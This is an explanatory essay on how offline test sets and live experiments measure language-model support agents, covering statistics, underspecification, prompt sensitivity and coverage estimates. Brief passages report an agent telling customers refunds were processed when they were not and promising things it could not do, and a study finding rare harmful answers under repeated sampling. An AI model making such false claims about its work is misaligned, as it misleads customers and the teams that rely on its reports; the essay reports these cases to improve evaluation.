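# Evaluating language-model agents: offline test sets and live experiments

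## Agents, test sets and live experiments

A language-model agent is software in which a language model works through a task in steps. The model calls tools, such as a search function or a payment system, and uses the results to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write code, gather research and answer customers, and the teams that run them change them often. Before replacing an old version, the team wants to know whether the new one does better. It can find out through offline evaluation, running the agent on a fixed collection of prepared cases, called the test set, with no users present. It can also run a live experiment, which web companies call an A/B test. The team gives the new version to a random share of real users and compares their results with those of users who still have the old one.

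An imaginary online shop has a support agent that resolves 70 percent of the conversations that reach it. The shop keeps a test set of 500 cases, and its live experiments put either 2,000 or 500,000 users on each version, depending on how busy the shop is. For simplicity, each user has one conversation. These figures are realistic. Fin's *why not just ship it*, a post by the maker of a commercial support agent, gives a resolution rate of 76 percent, up from around 30 percent when the agent launched in early 2023. According to episode notes from the podcast The Experimentation Edge, the same company's experiments gather millions of samples in days, so a large vendor could reach 500,000 users per version. A shop with 200 support conversations a day would need almost three weeks to fill two groups of 2,000.

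### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model, a prompt, a set of tools and the ordinary software around them. The prompt contains the standing instructions that accompany every task. The software assembles the model's input, enforces limits and passes some customers on to a human. In its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this software the harness and explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

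A team can therefore change an agent without changing its model. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a language-model system that filters false alarms in the company's search for leaked passwords and keys. The company's engineers reran their offline evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the way the input was built or the surrounding logic. They made one major change at a time so they could tell which one had changed the score.

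### One test case, from input to score

A test case is one prepared input or task and a way of scoring the result. For the shop, the input might be a message from an annoyed customer who wants a refund, with a copy of the order database in a known state. The agent asks for an order number, checks the customer's identity with one tool, fetches the refund policy with another, issues the refund and writes a reply. A second language model often plays the customer and answers the agent's questions.

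The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that a refund has gone through when the database shows no refund, and a scorer that checked only the final message would miss this.

A grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, scores the agent's work. In an example from Anthropic, a program grades a refund case by checking that the ticket is closed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through for no more than 100 dollars, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. Such checks are cheap and give the same result every time, but they also fail good work that takes an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, one grader rejected the answer 96.12 because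 the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by further digits. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on the benchmark, then 95 percent after researchers fixed faults of this sort and put the model in a less restrictive harness.

It is harder to write code that checks whether the agent explained the refund clearly, so teams use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a written rubric. In 2024 Fin let its agent read the whole conversation with a customer instead of only a summary. A judge that flags answers unsupported by the source documents then flagged many more, because the agent had started to promise things it could not do and to tell customers that it had already processed their refunds. The company blocked the release, which had looked like an obvious improvement, and spent about two months on a version with a higher resolution rate and fewer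 false statements than the original.

LLM judges make mistakes. When Fin runs the same judge twice on the same answer, some verdicts flip. A comparison with human labels once showed that its judges of rule-following were too harsh and would have kept failing good changes. Teams usually correct the judges against human grades. Because people are slow and expensive, most teams have them grade a sample and leave the rest to programs and models.

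The agent's behavior also varies between runs, which is known as run noise. It may pass the refund case in the morning and fail it in the afternoon with nothing changed, so teams often run each case several times. An agent that passes a case 75 percent of the time will pass three runs in a row only about 42 percent of the time, which matters if customers expect it to work every time.

In the simplest arrangement, a test set's score is the share of cases that the agent passes. To judge a change, the team runs the old and new versions on the same cases and takes the difference. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the change the team hopes to detect. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks from real failures a great start. According to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), the sets that engineers rerun with each code change often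 contain 100 or more examples, covering core features, past bugs and known edge cases. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) scored each version of a deployed assistant on 4,832 fixed cases. The shop's 500 cases are a respectable number for a product team.

### One live experiment, from assignment to interval

Suppose the shop's team rewrites the prompt so that the agent asks a clarifying question before it searches the help pages. In a live experiment, software randomly assigns each customer to one of two versions of the agent, called arms. The existing version is the control. Because the assignment is random, the arms receive much the same mix of patient and impatient customers, and of easy and hopeless problems. If their results then differ, either the new prompt or chance caused the difference.

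The team has to decide beforehand what counts as a result. Schultzberg (2026), who also uses a support agent as the example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, counts a conversation as resolved if the agent does not hand the customer to a human and the customer does not come back about the problem within seven days. Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms it or no human was needed afterwards. Neither definition is quite the same as customer satisfaction. A seven-day window also means the team must wait a week after the last customer enters before it can read the results.

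Suppose the control resolves 1,400 of its 2,000 conversations (70 percent) and the new version resolves 1,460 of its 2,000 (73 percent). The observed difference is 3 percentage points. The team wants to know the effect, which is the difference in average outcome that the change causes. The 3 points are an estimate of the effect, and another 4,000 customers would have produced a somewhat different number.

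The standard error is the typical size of the gap between an estimate and the truth that arises by chance. In this experiment it is about 1.4 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.2 to 5.8 points. With 500,000 users in each arm and the same two percentages, the interval would shrink to between 2.8 and 3.2 points. Both intervals exclude zero, which is the usual criterion for calling a result statistically significant, but only the larger experiment would let the team estimate the new prompt's effect precisely.

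Over many experiments whose assumptions hold, 95 percent of the intervals computed this way will contain the true effect. Any particular interval either contains it or does not, so the first interval does not mean that the true effect has a 95 percent chance of lying between 0.2 and 5.8. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading among the common mistakes in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They are just as firm that an interval that includes zero does not prove that a change has no effect. This second mistake does more damage to release decisions. An interval from −1 to 5 points is compatible with no effect, but also with an improvement that the shop would welcome.

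Before starting an experiment, the team can work out whether it is likely to detect an effect. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment of a given size will produce a significant result if the true effect has a given size. By convention, designers aim for 80 percent. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect with that probability, which is roughly 2.8 standard errors. For the shop, this is about 4 points with 2,000 users per arm and about a quarter of a point with 500,000. The team was therefore rather lucky with the small experiment above, because if the new prompt truly adds 3 points, an experiment of that size will miss the improvement nearly half the time.

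Even with 80 percent power, two studies of the same real effect often disagree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that both find the effect 64 percent of the time, and only one finds it 32 percent of the time. If only one of two product teams finds the effect, they could easily conclude that their results conflict.

These terms apply to test sets as well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to compute standard errors for language-model test scores, which researchers often report without them. But the interval around an offline score covers only random variation in which cases the set contains and how the runs went. If the cases are unlike what customers write, adding more like them will narrow the interval without making the score more relevant.

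### Two lines of descent

Offline evaluation comes partly from software testing, where programmers keep a set of inputs with known correct results and rerun them after each change to check that nothing has broken. GitHub treats its offline evaluation as something close to an integration test, which checks that the parts of a system work together. Offline evaluation also comes from machine-learning benchmarks, for which researchers split their data, train models on one portion and rank them on the rest. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates this practice to the late 1950s and its popularity to the late 1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, traces the modern form to work on speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when researchers began to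 share public training data and submit their systems to a common referee for scoring. They could then evaluate an experiment every hour, rather than getting results about twice a year.

Much of the method behind live experiments comes from the same early twentieth-century family of designs as medicine's randomised controlled trials, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020). Web companies made such experiments cheap to run. At Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, about two-thirds of the promising ideas that teams built and tested failed to improve the measure they were meant to improve. In heavily optimised products such as search engines, 80 to 90 percent failed. These companies commonly run each experiment on over a million users, because small effects are worth a lot of money to a large business and detecting an effect half the size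 takes four times as many users.

A test set for an agent combines two older tools, the software test and the benchmark. As in a software test, each case specifies a requirement, such as verifying the customer's identity before issuing a refund. As in a benchmark, the cases are a sample, and the overall score is used to estimate performance on a much larger body of work. A set of 500 cases may serve one of these purposes well and the other badly. It may also serve neither for a customer whose problem resembles none of the cases. Since customers can type whatever they like, it is unclear how much of an agent's proper behaviour a list of cases can specify.

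A second question is whether to release a change. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* assigns offline evaluation to verification, which checks that output meets a standard of quality, and experiments to validation, which checks that real users respond as the team predicted. In Schultzberg's statistical terms, every change has one true effect on the test set and another on users, and offline scores measure only the first. The shop's new prompt might raise the share of replies that a judge marks correct but also lead customers, tired of clarifying questions, to ask for a human more often. The shop with 500,000 users per arm can run an experiment to find out, but the shop with 2,000 may have little besides its 500 test cases to go on and has to decide whether they justify a release.

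## Why a list of test cases does not specify an agent's behaviour

A specification defines which responses are acceptable for any input the agent may receive, while a list of test cases does so only for the inputs on the list. The shop's 500 cases can therefore specify its agent's behaviour only if the team can generalise from them to the messages that customers will write. Programmers can often generalise from test cases in ordinary software, but this mostly fails with a language-model agent, for several reasons, some stronger than others.

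### Many rules fit the same cases

However long a list of test cases is, agents that follow different rules can pass all of it and still behave differently on other cases. Suppose three of the shop's cases are refund requests. According to the answer key, the agent should refund a 20-dollar order after 5 days and an 80-dollar order after 12 days, and refuse to refund a 150-dollar order after 40 days. An agent that refunds only orders under 100 dollars passes all three, and so does an agent that refunds only orders returned within 30 days. If a customer wants to return a 150-dollar coat after a week, the first agent refuses and the second gives a refund. The team could add the coat to the list, but an agent that follows the 30-day rule until a customer threatens to leave a bad review would still pass.

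In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), Edsger Dijkstra described a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This is slightly too strong because, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, tests prove a function correct for the inputs tried, and for every input if there are few enough to try them all. Neither exception helps much with an agent that lets customers type anything. Because of run noise, passing a test once does not even prove that the agent will handle the same message correctly next time.

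D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this problem occurs in practice. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting values. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data,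 since nothing in that data determines which of them the developer gets.

The copies diverged little when the researchers changed the brightness of the images, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But language models diverged too. A hundred models built on BERT, an early language model, all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent at working out whom a pronoun refers to, yet some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which professions women have. Similarly, when two prompts both pass 350 of an agent team's 500 cases, the tie is no reason to think that they will treat the coat the same way.

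### When one case can stand for many

Software testers can still learn a lot from a short list of test cases because they can read the code. If a refund program compares the price with 100 dollars, tests at 99, 100 and 101 dollars cover nearly everything that can go wrong with the comparison. The tester can see that prices of 37 and 38 dollars take the same branch, so one case can stand for a whole class. Dijkstra likewise concluded from the multiplier that someone who treats a mechanism as a black box can only sample its behaviour, and needs to know its structure to conclude more.

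Nobody can yet tell from a language model's weights which messages it will treat alike. A tester may assume that it will treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" the same way, but has to check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by rewriting each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others, and the latest ones were generally only modestly better. Most of the agents nevertheless coped well when tools timed out or returned data in a different format.

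In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) found that agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9 percent of their runs with the original instructions, but 88.1 percent after Gupta reworded the instructions, added irrelevant details and had the user correct themselves midway. The test had only 20 tasks, and a correction midway changes more than the wording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports a more extreme case among agents in simulated public-service settings. One model stated that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another. That experiment had only ten runs per wording, and the models' broad type of outcome stayed the same throughout.

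Earlier researchers found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats of the same questions, according to the review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raised a serious objection to this evidence in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where they found that much of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing came from graders that marked correct answers wrong. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, one model's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 phrasings when a rigid program scored the answers. When an LLM judge scored them for meaning, the standard deviation across phrasings fell from 28 points to half a point.

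But Hua and colleagues also had people grade individual answers on samples from six benchmarks. Only 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 phrasings, and only 52 percent did on the benchmark with the least agreement. The researchers had set the models to give the same output each time, so random variation between runs does not explain the changes. The average can stay almost the same despite these changes if a new phrasing breaks about as many answers as it fixes. This is reassuring about a test set's overall score, but it is a problem for a team that treats each case as a requirement. The team learns less about other refund requests from a pass on one than a programmer learns from testing one branch of a program.

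### Criteria that emerge from reading outputs

The shop can look up the right answer to a refund case in its policy, but many tasks have no such answer. There are many good ways to tell a customer that the shop will not take the coat back, and the team may not know what it dislikes in a reply until it has read some bad ones.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a small task. A model had to identify up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants graded the outputs as good or bad, and a tool searched for checks that matched their grades. Participants discovered many of the criteria they needed for grading only as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind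 of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

Participants sometimes agreed on the wording of a criterion but disagreed about what it meant. All of them wanted no entities with hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore Nike if the tweet mentioned only "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The tool gave both participants the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched only one participant's grades. A third participant twice marked an output as bad, despite thinking it acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

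Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled if they had had more than 40 minutes. People were adapting their criteria to what the model produced, and a new model or prompt will produce something else. The study had only nine participants and one small task, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But it could easily happen at the shop, where the team might not think to write a rule against apologising four times in one message until the agent had done it. A team that fixes its test cases and scoring rules before seeing the agent's outputs can miss rules that it would have added after seeing them.

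An open-ended question can help a grader catch some faults that nobody foresaw, but turning the question into a list of criteria gives it the same weakness as a list of test cases. In an experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), language models revised the checklists that an LLM judge used to grade reports. One model replaced a general question about whether the report was complete with a list of the items it expected, and the share of unforeseen omissions that the judge caught fell from 100 to 25 percent.

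### How conversations branch

In a conversation, the agent's own reply affects the next input. Suppose that at each turn the shop's agent can sensibly ask for an order number, explain the refund policy or offer a replacement, and the customer can then cooperate, object or change the subject. One exchange can then go 9 ways, two can go 81 ways and three can go 729 ways, which is already more than the shop's 500 test cases. After five exchanges there are 59,049 paths, and the test cases would cover less than 1 percent of them even if each took a different path. The count is crude, because real customers can reply in far more than three ways, while many of the paths are rare or lead to the same outcome.

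Ordinary programs branch too. Dijkstra, in *Structured programming*, a working paper of 1969, considered a program with a series of two-way choices. Ten choices make 1,024 routes, and reasoning about every route would take 10,240 steps. But a programmer can work out the net effect of each choice separately and then ignore which way it went, which takes only 30 steps. This works if the rest of the program depends only on that net effect. A language model, however, takes the whole conversation as its input at every step, so a misunderstanding in the second message, or an angry remark in the first, can still affect what it does in the tenth. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly notes that the effects of a misread instruction can grow through an agent's later actions.

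An agent can take different paths through the same test case. When Rabanser and colleagues repeated the same tasks, with the models' randomness set to zero where the makers allowed it, the agents chose much the same kinds of action but often in a different order. A script of customer messages written for an old version of an agent may also make no sense once the new version asks a different question, which is one reason teams use simulated users.

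Grading the outcome instead of the path makes the problem smaller. Gupta counts two runs as equivalent if both leave the system in a state that meets the goal. For the shop, thousands of paths then reduce to a few outcomes, such as a correct refund, a wrong refund or none. The team can score any conversation it runs, but it still does not know which untested paths end in a wrong refund.

### The same question in different accounts

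An answer can also depend on who is asking. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, put the same questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash in two ways. Offline, they sent each question repeatedly through the developers' APIs, where the model had no memory of any user. In the field, they paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste each question into a new chat and copy the answer into a survey. The participants were Americans, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

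Each participant asked 13 questions. Nine were requests for recommendations, such as five films for tonight or five companies the user might like. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two were from ETHICS, a benchmark that asks whether an action is morally acceptable. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose benchmark questions on which the models' answers had varied in offline tests, so the study does not show how often history changes the answer to a typical benchmark question.

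The answers in users' accounts varied more than the offline ones on all nine requests for recommendations, by all three of the study's measures of variety. When asked for companies, the model recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent offline, but 35 and 37 percent in users' accounts. The answers to the MMLU questions also varied more in users' accounts. On one question, users collectively received all four possible answers, including some that never came up offline.

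Wang and colleagues then tried to imitate real accounts with what they call sock puppets. Before each question, they gave the model either a random conversation from a public collection of chats, a conversation on a related subject or a short description of an invented user. The descriptions tended to produce the most varied recommendations, exceeding even the variation in real accounts. They also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten random conversations and ten descriptions. Gemini scored lower in every one of these runs than in any offline run. The scores varied by an amount comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. On 23 percent of the questions, adding a random conversation led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs.

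The study is good evidence that a bare model and a model in someone's account can answer the same question differently, but weaker evidence that the user's history is the reason. ChatGPT and Gemini surround the model with their own instructions and software, which may account for part of the gap, and the researchers report no comparison with fresh, empty accounts. The sock puppets strengthen the case for user history, since they changed only the context and the answers still changed. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey did not finish it, often because they did not want to log in or found the chatbot slow. In a check of 32 working links to participants' chats, 27 held a correct response to the right question, and 4 continued an earlier conversation against instructions. Differences between answers are also not necessarily errors, since restaurant recommendations, for example, should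 depend on where the user lives.

A team choosing between two versions of an agent mainly needs to know whether history changes the difference between their scores. If a record of past complaints lowers both scores equally, test cases without history will still show which version is better. Wang and colleagues write that personalisation causes enough variation to reorder a leaderboard completely, but they compared the spread in scores for two models with published gaps between other models, and did not test whether the order would change. If the shop's agent can see a customer's earlier orders and complaints, a test case with an empty record represents only new customers.

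### Tuning against the list

A test set also loses value with use. Suppose the agent fails the case with the coat, and an engineer adds a sentence about coats to the prompt. The case now passes, but the team still doesn't know whether the agent would handle boots correctly. If the team fixed every failure this way, the agent could score 100 percent with a prompt full of special instructions, and the score would measure only how well it follows them.

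A team can overfit a prompt to its test cases even if nobody writes instructions for particular cases. Suppose the team tries 20 new prompts that, like the old one, would each pass 70 percent of cases in the long run. On 500 cases, each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the prompts' failures were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 74 percent by luck. In practice the lead would be smaller, because some cases are hard for every prompt, but the team would still pick a prompt whose advantage would disappear on fresh cases.

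Much of the public evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software faults and existing tests grade the repairs. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that developers often tune the software around the model on parts of the same benchmark. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues found models still repaired most SWE-bench issues but did worse on issues from outside the benchmark, which suggests some memorisation. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that several leading agents lost between 11 and 17 points under stricter tests. One agent rose from eighth place to second and another fell from fifteenth to twenty-second, so the original scores had not even ranked the agents reliably. Tuning may not have caused those losses, because the original tests accepted some wrong repairs and would have done so even for an agent whose developers had never seen the tests.

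Teams usually guard against tuning an agent to its test cases by holding some cases back and running them only on the version they intend to release. This works as long as nobody uses the results to choose the next prompt. A team that checks the held-out cases every week is in effect tuning to those cases too.

### What a list can do, and what can do the rest

Many teams would reply that they never meant their list as a specification. Some of the cases guard against known faults. If the agent once refunded the same order twice, the team can recreate that situation in a test case to check whether the fault has returned. The arguments above don't count against this use, although the team should run the case several times and in several wordings. If the agent does well, this fault has probably not come back, but the team learns little about other faults.

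The specification can be a set of written principles. The shop might write that the agent refunds any order returned within 30 days, never pays back more than the customer paid, and always checks the customer's identity first. These principles settle the case of the coat without a test. The test cases then provide evidence of whether the agent follows the principles. D'Amour and colleagues describe much the same arrangement for machine-learning models, in which the developer states the expected behaviour in a "contract" and then uses stress tests to look for violations. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) describes a system for testing whole applications that derives its rules from the product's requirements document and reads the code only to find inputs that might break them. If it took the rules from the code, it could treat an existing fault as intended behaviour.

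Written principles therefore provide the generality that a list lacks, but they work less well where they need interpretation. "Make an exception if the customer has a good reason" applies to every conversation but rarely determines what the agent should do. The participants who changed their minds about proper nouns also had a written criterion, and their interpretation of it changed. A team will still have to read outputs and revise its principles, and examples are often the clearest way to explain what a principle means.

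A computer can generate test cases from a principle. In property-based testing, a programmer writes down a property that should always hold and a way to generate random inputs. The method dates from a tool called QuickCheck, released in 2000. *PBT-Bench* (2026) explains that the software searches for an input that violates the property, then reduces it to the smallest example that still fails. The shop could generate 10,000 conversations and check that no refund exceeded the price, without writing an expected answer for any of them.

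Metamorphic testing is useful when testers don't know the right output but know how a change in the input should affect it. A tester may not know the square of a large number, but knows that changing the number's sign should leave the square the same. For the shop, rewording a request should not change the refund. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three language models, based on 36 such relations. On average, 18 percent of the tests failed. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62 percent were real faults. The others included cases where the rewording might have changed the meaning or both answers might have been acceptable.

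Generated tests solve much of the wording problem, and they are harder to overfit because the team can produce new ones for each run. But they check only the stated properties. An agent that refused every refund would pass a test that it never refunds too much, and a test that it gives the same answer however the customer phrases the request. The generator also produces only the kinds of conversation its author thought of.

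The shop can enforce a few principles in code rather than just test for them. The model is a black box, but the refund tool is ordinary software, and a programmer can make it reject any amount above the price of the order. That limit holds in all 59,049 paths and in conversations nobody has imagined. However, it cannot make the agent polite or able to recognise a good reason for an exception.

A list of cases can also serve as a sample. If the team draws 500 conversations at random from last month's, the pass rate estimates how the agent would do on the whole month's conversations, just as a pollster can estimate an election result without asking every voter. The number of possible paths does not matter for this purpose, and the stable averages that Hua and colleagues found suggest that small differences in wording matter little. However, the average may hide a rare but serious fault, and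 it applies only to conversations like those in the sample. A set built mainly from past bugs and edge cases is not a random sample, so the team cannot use its pass rate to estimate how often the agent will fail with next week's customers.

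## How much of real use a test set covers

Most teams choose at least some of their test cases by writing them by hand, collecting them from bug reports or picking them for difficulty, instead of drawing the whole set at random from real conversations. Each of these methods leaves out different kinds of real use.

### Four ways to build a test set

A team can write test cases by hand before the agent has any users. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, which Meta tests on 519 questions written by its analysts. Analysts know which questions matter, but they can only write the ones they think of, and they probably phrase them more carefully than a colleague in a hurry would. The pass rate on those 519 questions could therefore be higher or lower than the share of users' questions that the agent answers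 correctly, and the team can't calculate one from the other.

Anthropic recommends drawing test cases from user-reported failures in the bug tracker and support queue to keep the test set close to actual use. Real customers did run into these problems, but the cases are not a representative sample of use. Anthropic also warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe issues, and some version of the agent has already failed every one of these cases. The shop's agent might pass 40 percent of such a set and still resolve 70 percent of its conversations.

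A random sample of the logs supports estimates about all use, but only for the period it covers. In a June report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from one Tuesday would miss both patterns, so a team should sample over several weeks.

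The team must also decide whether to sample conversations or users, because sampling conversations gives frequent users more weight. Hicke and Tomlinson found in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) that frequent users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot wrote more complex messages than occasional ones and used it more for professional work. They also compared Copilot's logs with WildChat, a public collection of chats that many researchers use for realistic requests. WildChat contained far too many expert users and many automated requests, so it is a poor substitute for a product's own logs.

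Finally, a team may deliberately include extra hard cases, which makes the plain pass rate too low. The team can correct the rate if it knows how common each kind of case is in real use and draws at random within each kind. Suppose 5 percent of the shop's conversations concern customs charges, which the agent handles badly. The team draws 100 of these and 400 others, and the agent passes 40 of the 100 and 288 of the 400. The plain pass rate is 65.6 percent. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 72, or 70.4 percent. She and Lin used similar weights to shorten Meta's set, and 100 questions spread across the range of difficulty estimated the full set's score slightly more accurately than 100 random ones. But weighting can't add requests that are missing from the 519 questions the analysts wrote.

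### What 500 clean cases rule out

Suppose the shop's agent refunds an order to a stranger in a share *p* of conversations. The agent avoids the mistake in a random case with probability 1 − *p*, and in all of *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| How often the mistake happens | Chance of seeing it in 500 random cases | Expected number in 100,000 conversations |
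|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 1 |

With 200 conversations a day, the quiet shop would reach 100,000 in about 16 months. By then, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have happened about ten times. The test set had only a 5 percent chance of revealing it, and the team would need about 30,000 cases to raise that chance to 95 percent.

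The same formula shows how common a mistake could be if the team has not seen it in its 500 cases. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>500</sup> equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/500, or 0.6 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would be free of the mistake. Statisticians call the general result the rule of three: after *n* cases without the mistake, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. A rate of 0.6 percent would mean about 600 mistakes in 100,000 conversations. If the team finds one mistake in its 500 cases, the bound rises to just under 1 percent.

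This assumes that the cases are random and that the grader detects the mistake. It also assumes 500 separate cases, so running 50 cases ten times each does not count. Repeated runs can reveal failures that depend on random variation between runs, but not a failure that only an untested message would trigger.

Repeated runs can still change the result considerably. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

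### What hand-picked cases do better

If the team can anticipate the agent giving a refund to a stranger, it can write a case in which a stranger asks for one. Every run of the test set will then include that situation, whereas 500 random cases might not. A live experiment with 2,000 customers on the new version would have only an 18 percent chance of producing a mistake that affects one in 10,000 customers, and if it did, a real customer would be harmed.

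Hand-picking also lets a team test both when an agent should act and when it shouldn't. When Anthropic's engineers built tests for web search in Claude, they included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. A team that tests only the first kind may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Random traffic may contain too few questions of one kind to reveal such a problem.

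Difficult cases are also more useful for comparing versions, because a case that both versions always pass doesn't show which is better. But if the agent resists 19 of 20 thieves invented for the test, the team learns that a thief can fool it, not how many thieves will write in. It therefore makes sense to report separate scores for the hand-picked cases and the random sample.

### Kinds of request missing from the sample

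The team can use a random sample to estimate what share of customer conversations will be about subjects missing from the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of subjects that occur exactly once divided by the number of conversations in the sample. Suppose the team sorts 20 random conversations by subject and finds 8 about late parcels, 5 about refunds, 3 about discount codes, 2 about exchanges, 1 about customs charges and 1 about a lost gift receipt. Two subjects occur once, so about 2/20, or 10 percent, of all conversations should be about subjects missing from the sample.

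If we take each of the 20 conversations out in turn, 18 have a subject that appears among the other 19. The remaining 2, about the customs charge and the gift receipt, are on subjects that the rest of the sample lacks. By the same reasoning, if the shop's 500 cases are a random sample and include 25 subjects that occur once, we would estimate that 5 percent of future conversations, or 5,000 of the next 100,000, will be on subjects missing from those cases.

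An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error that holds however common or rare the subjects are. For 500 conversations the bound is very loose, putting the estimate within about 23 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent confidence. For 100,000 conversations it narrows to 1.6 points. The typical error is much smaller, probably a point or two for the shop.

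The estimated coverage depends heavily on how finely the team divides the subjects. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (*Blind-Spot Mass*, 2026) sorted motion-sensor recordings into 14 kinds by activity, then into 78 by also using the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The share of the data in thinly covered kinds rose as the division became finer. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the data lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. If the shop treated every conversation as unique, the Good–Turing estimate would be 100 percent. A more useful division would separate requests only where the agent has to do something different.

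Software testers have used the Good–Turing estimate to put an upper limit on the risk of undiscovered faults. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a program that generated 63.6 million inputs for an image library without causing a crash. Exactly 447 of the paths through the code had been taken only once, so the next input had an estimated chance of about 7 in a million of taking a new path. Böhme counted any crash as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a crash could be no higher than that estimate. The shop could use the same argument, but its upper limit would be 5 percent, much weaker than the 0.6 percent from the rule of three. With only 500 cases, Good–Turing is more useful for showing how much variety the sample lacks, though the agent may handle many of the missing subjects well.

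### Forecasting failures from near misses

An agent that passes every test case may still have come closer to failing some than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures at a larger scale. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for one particular answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

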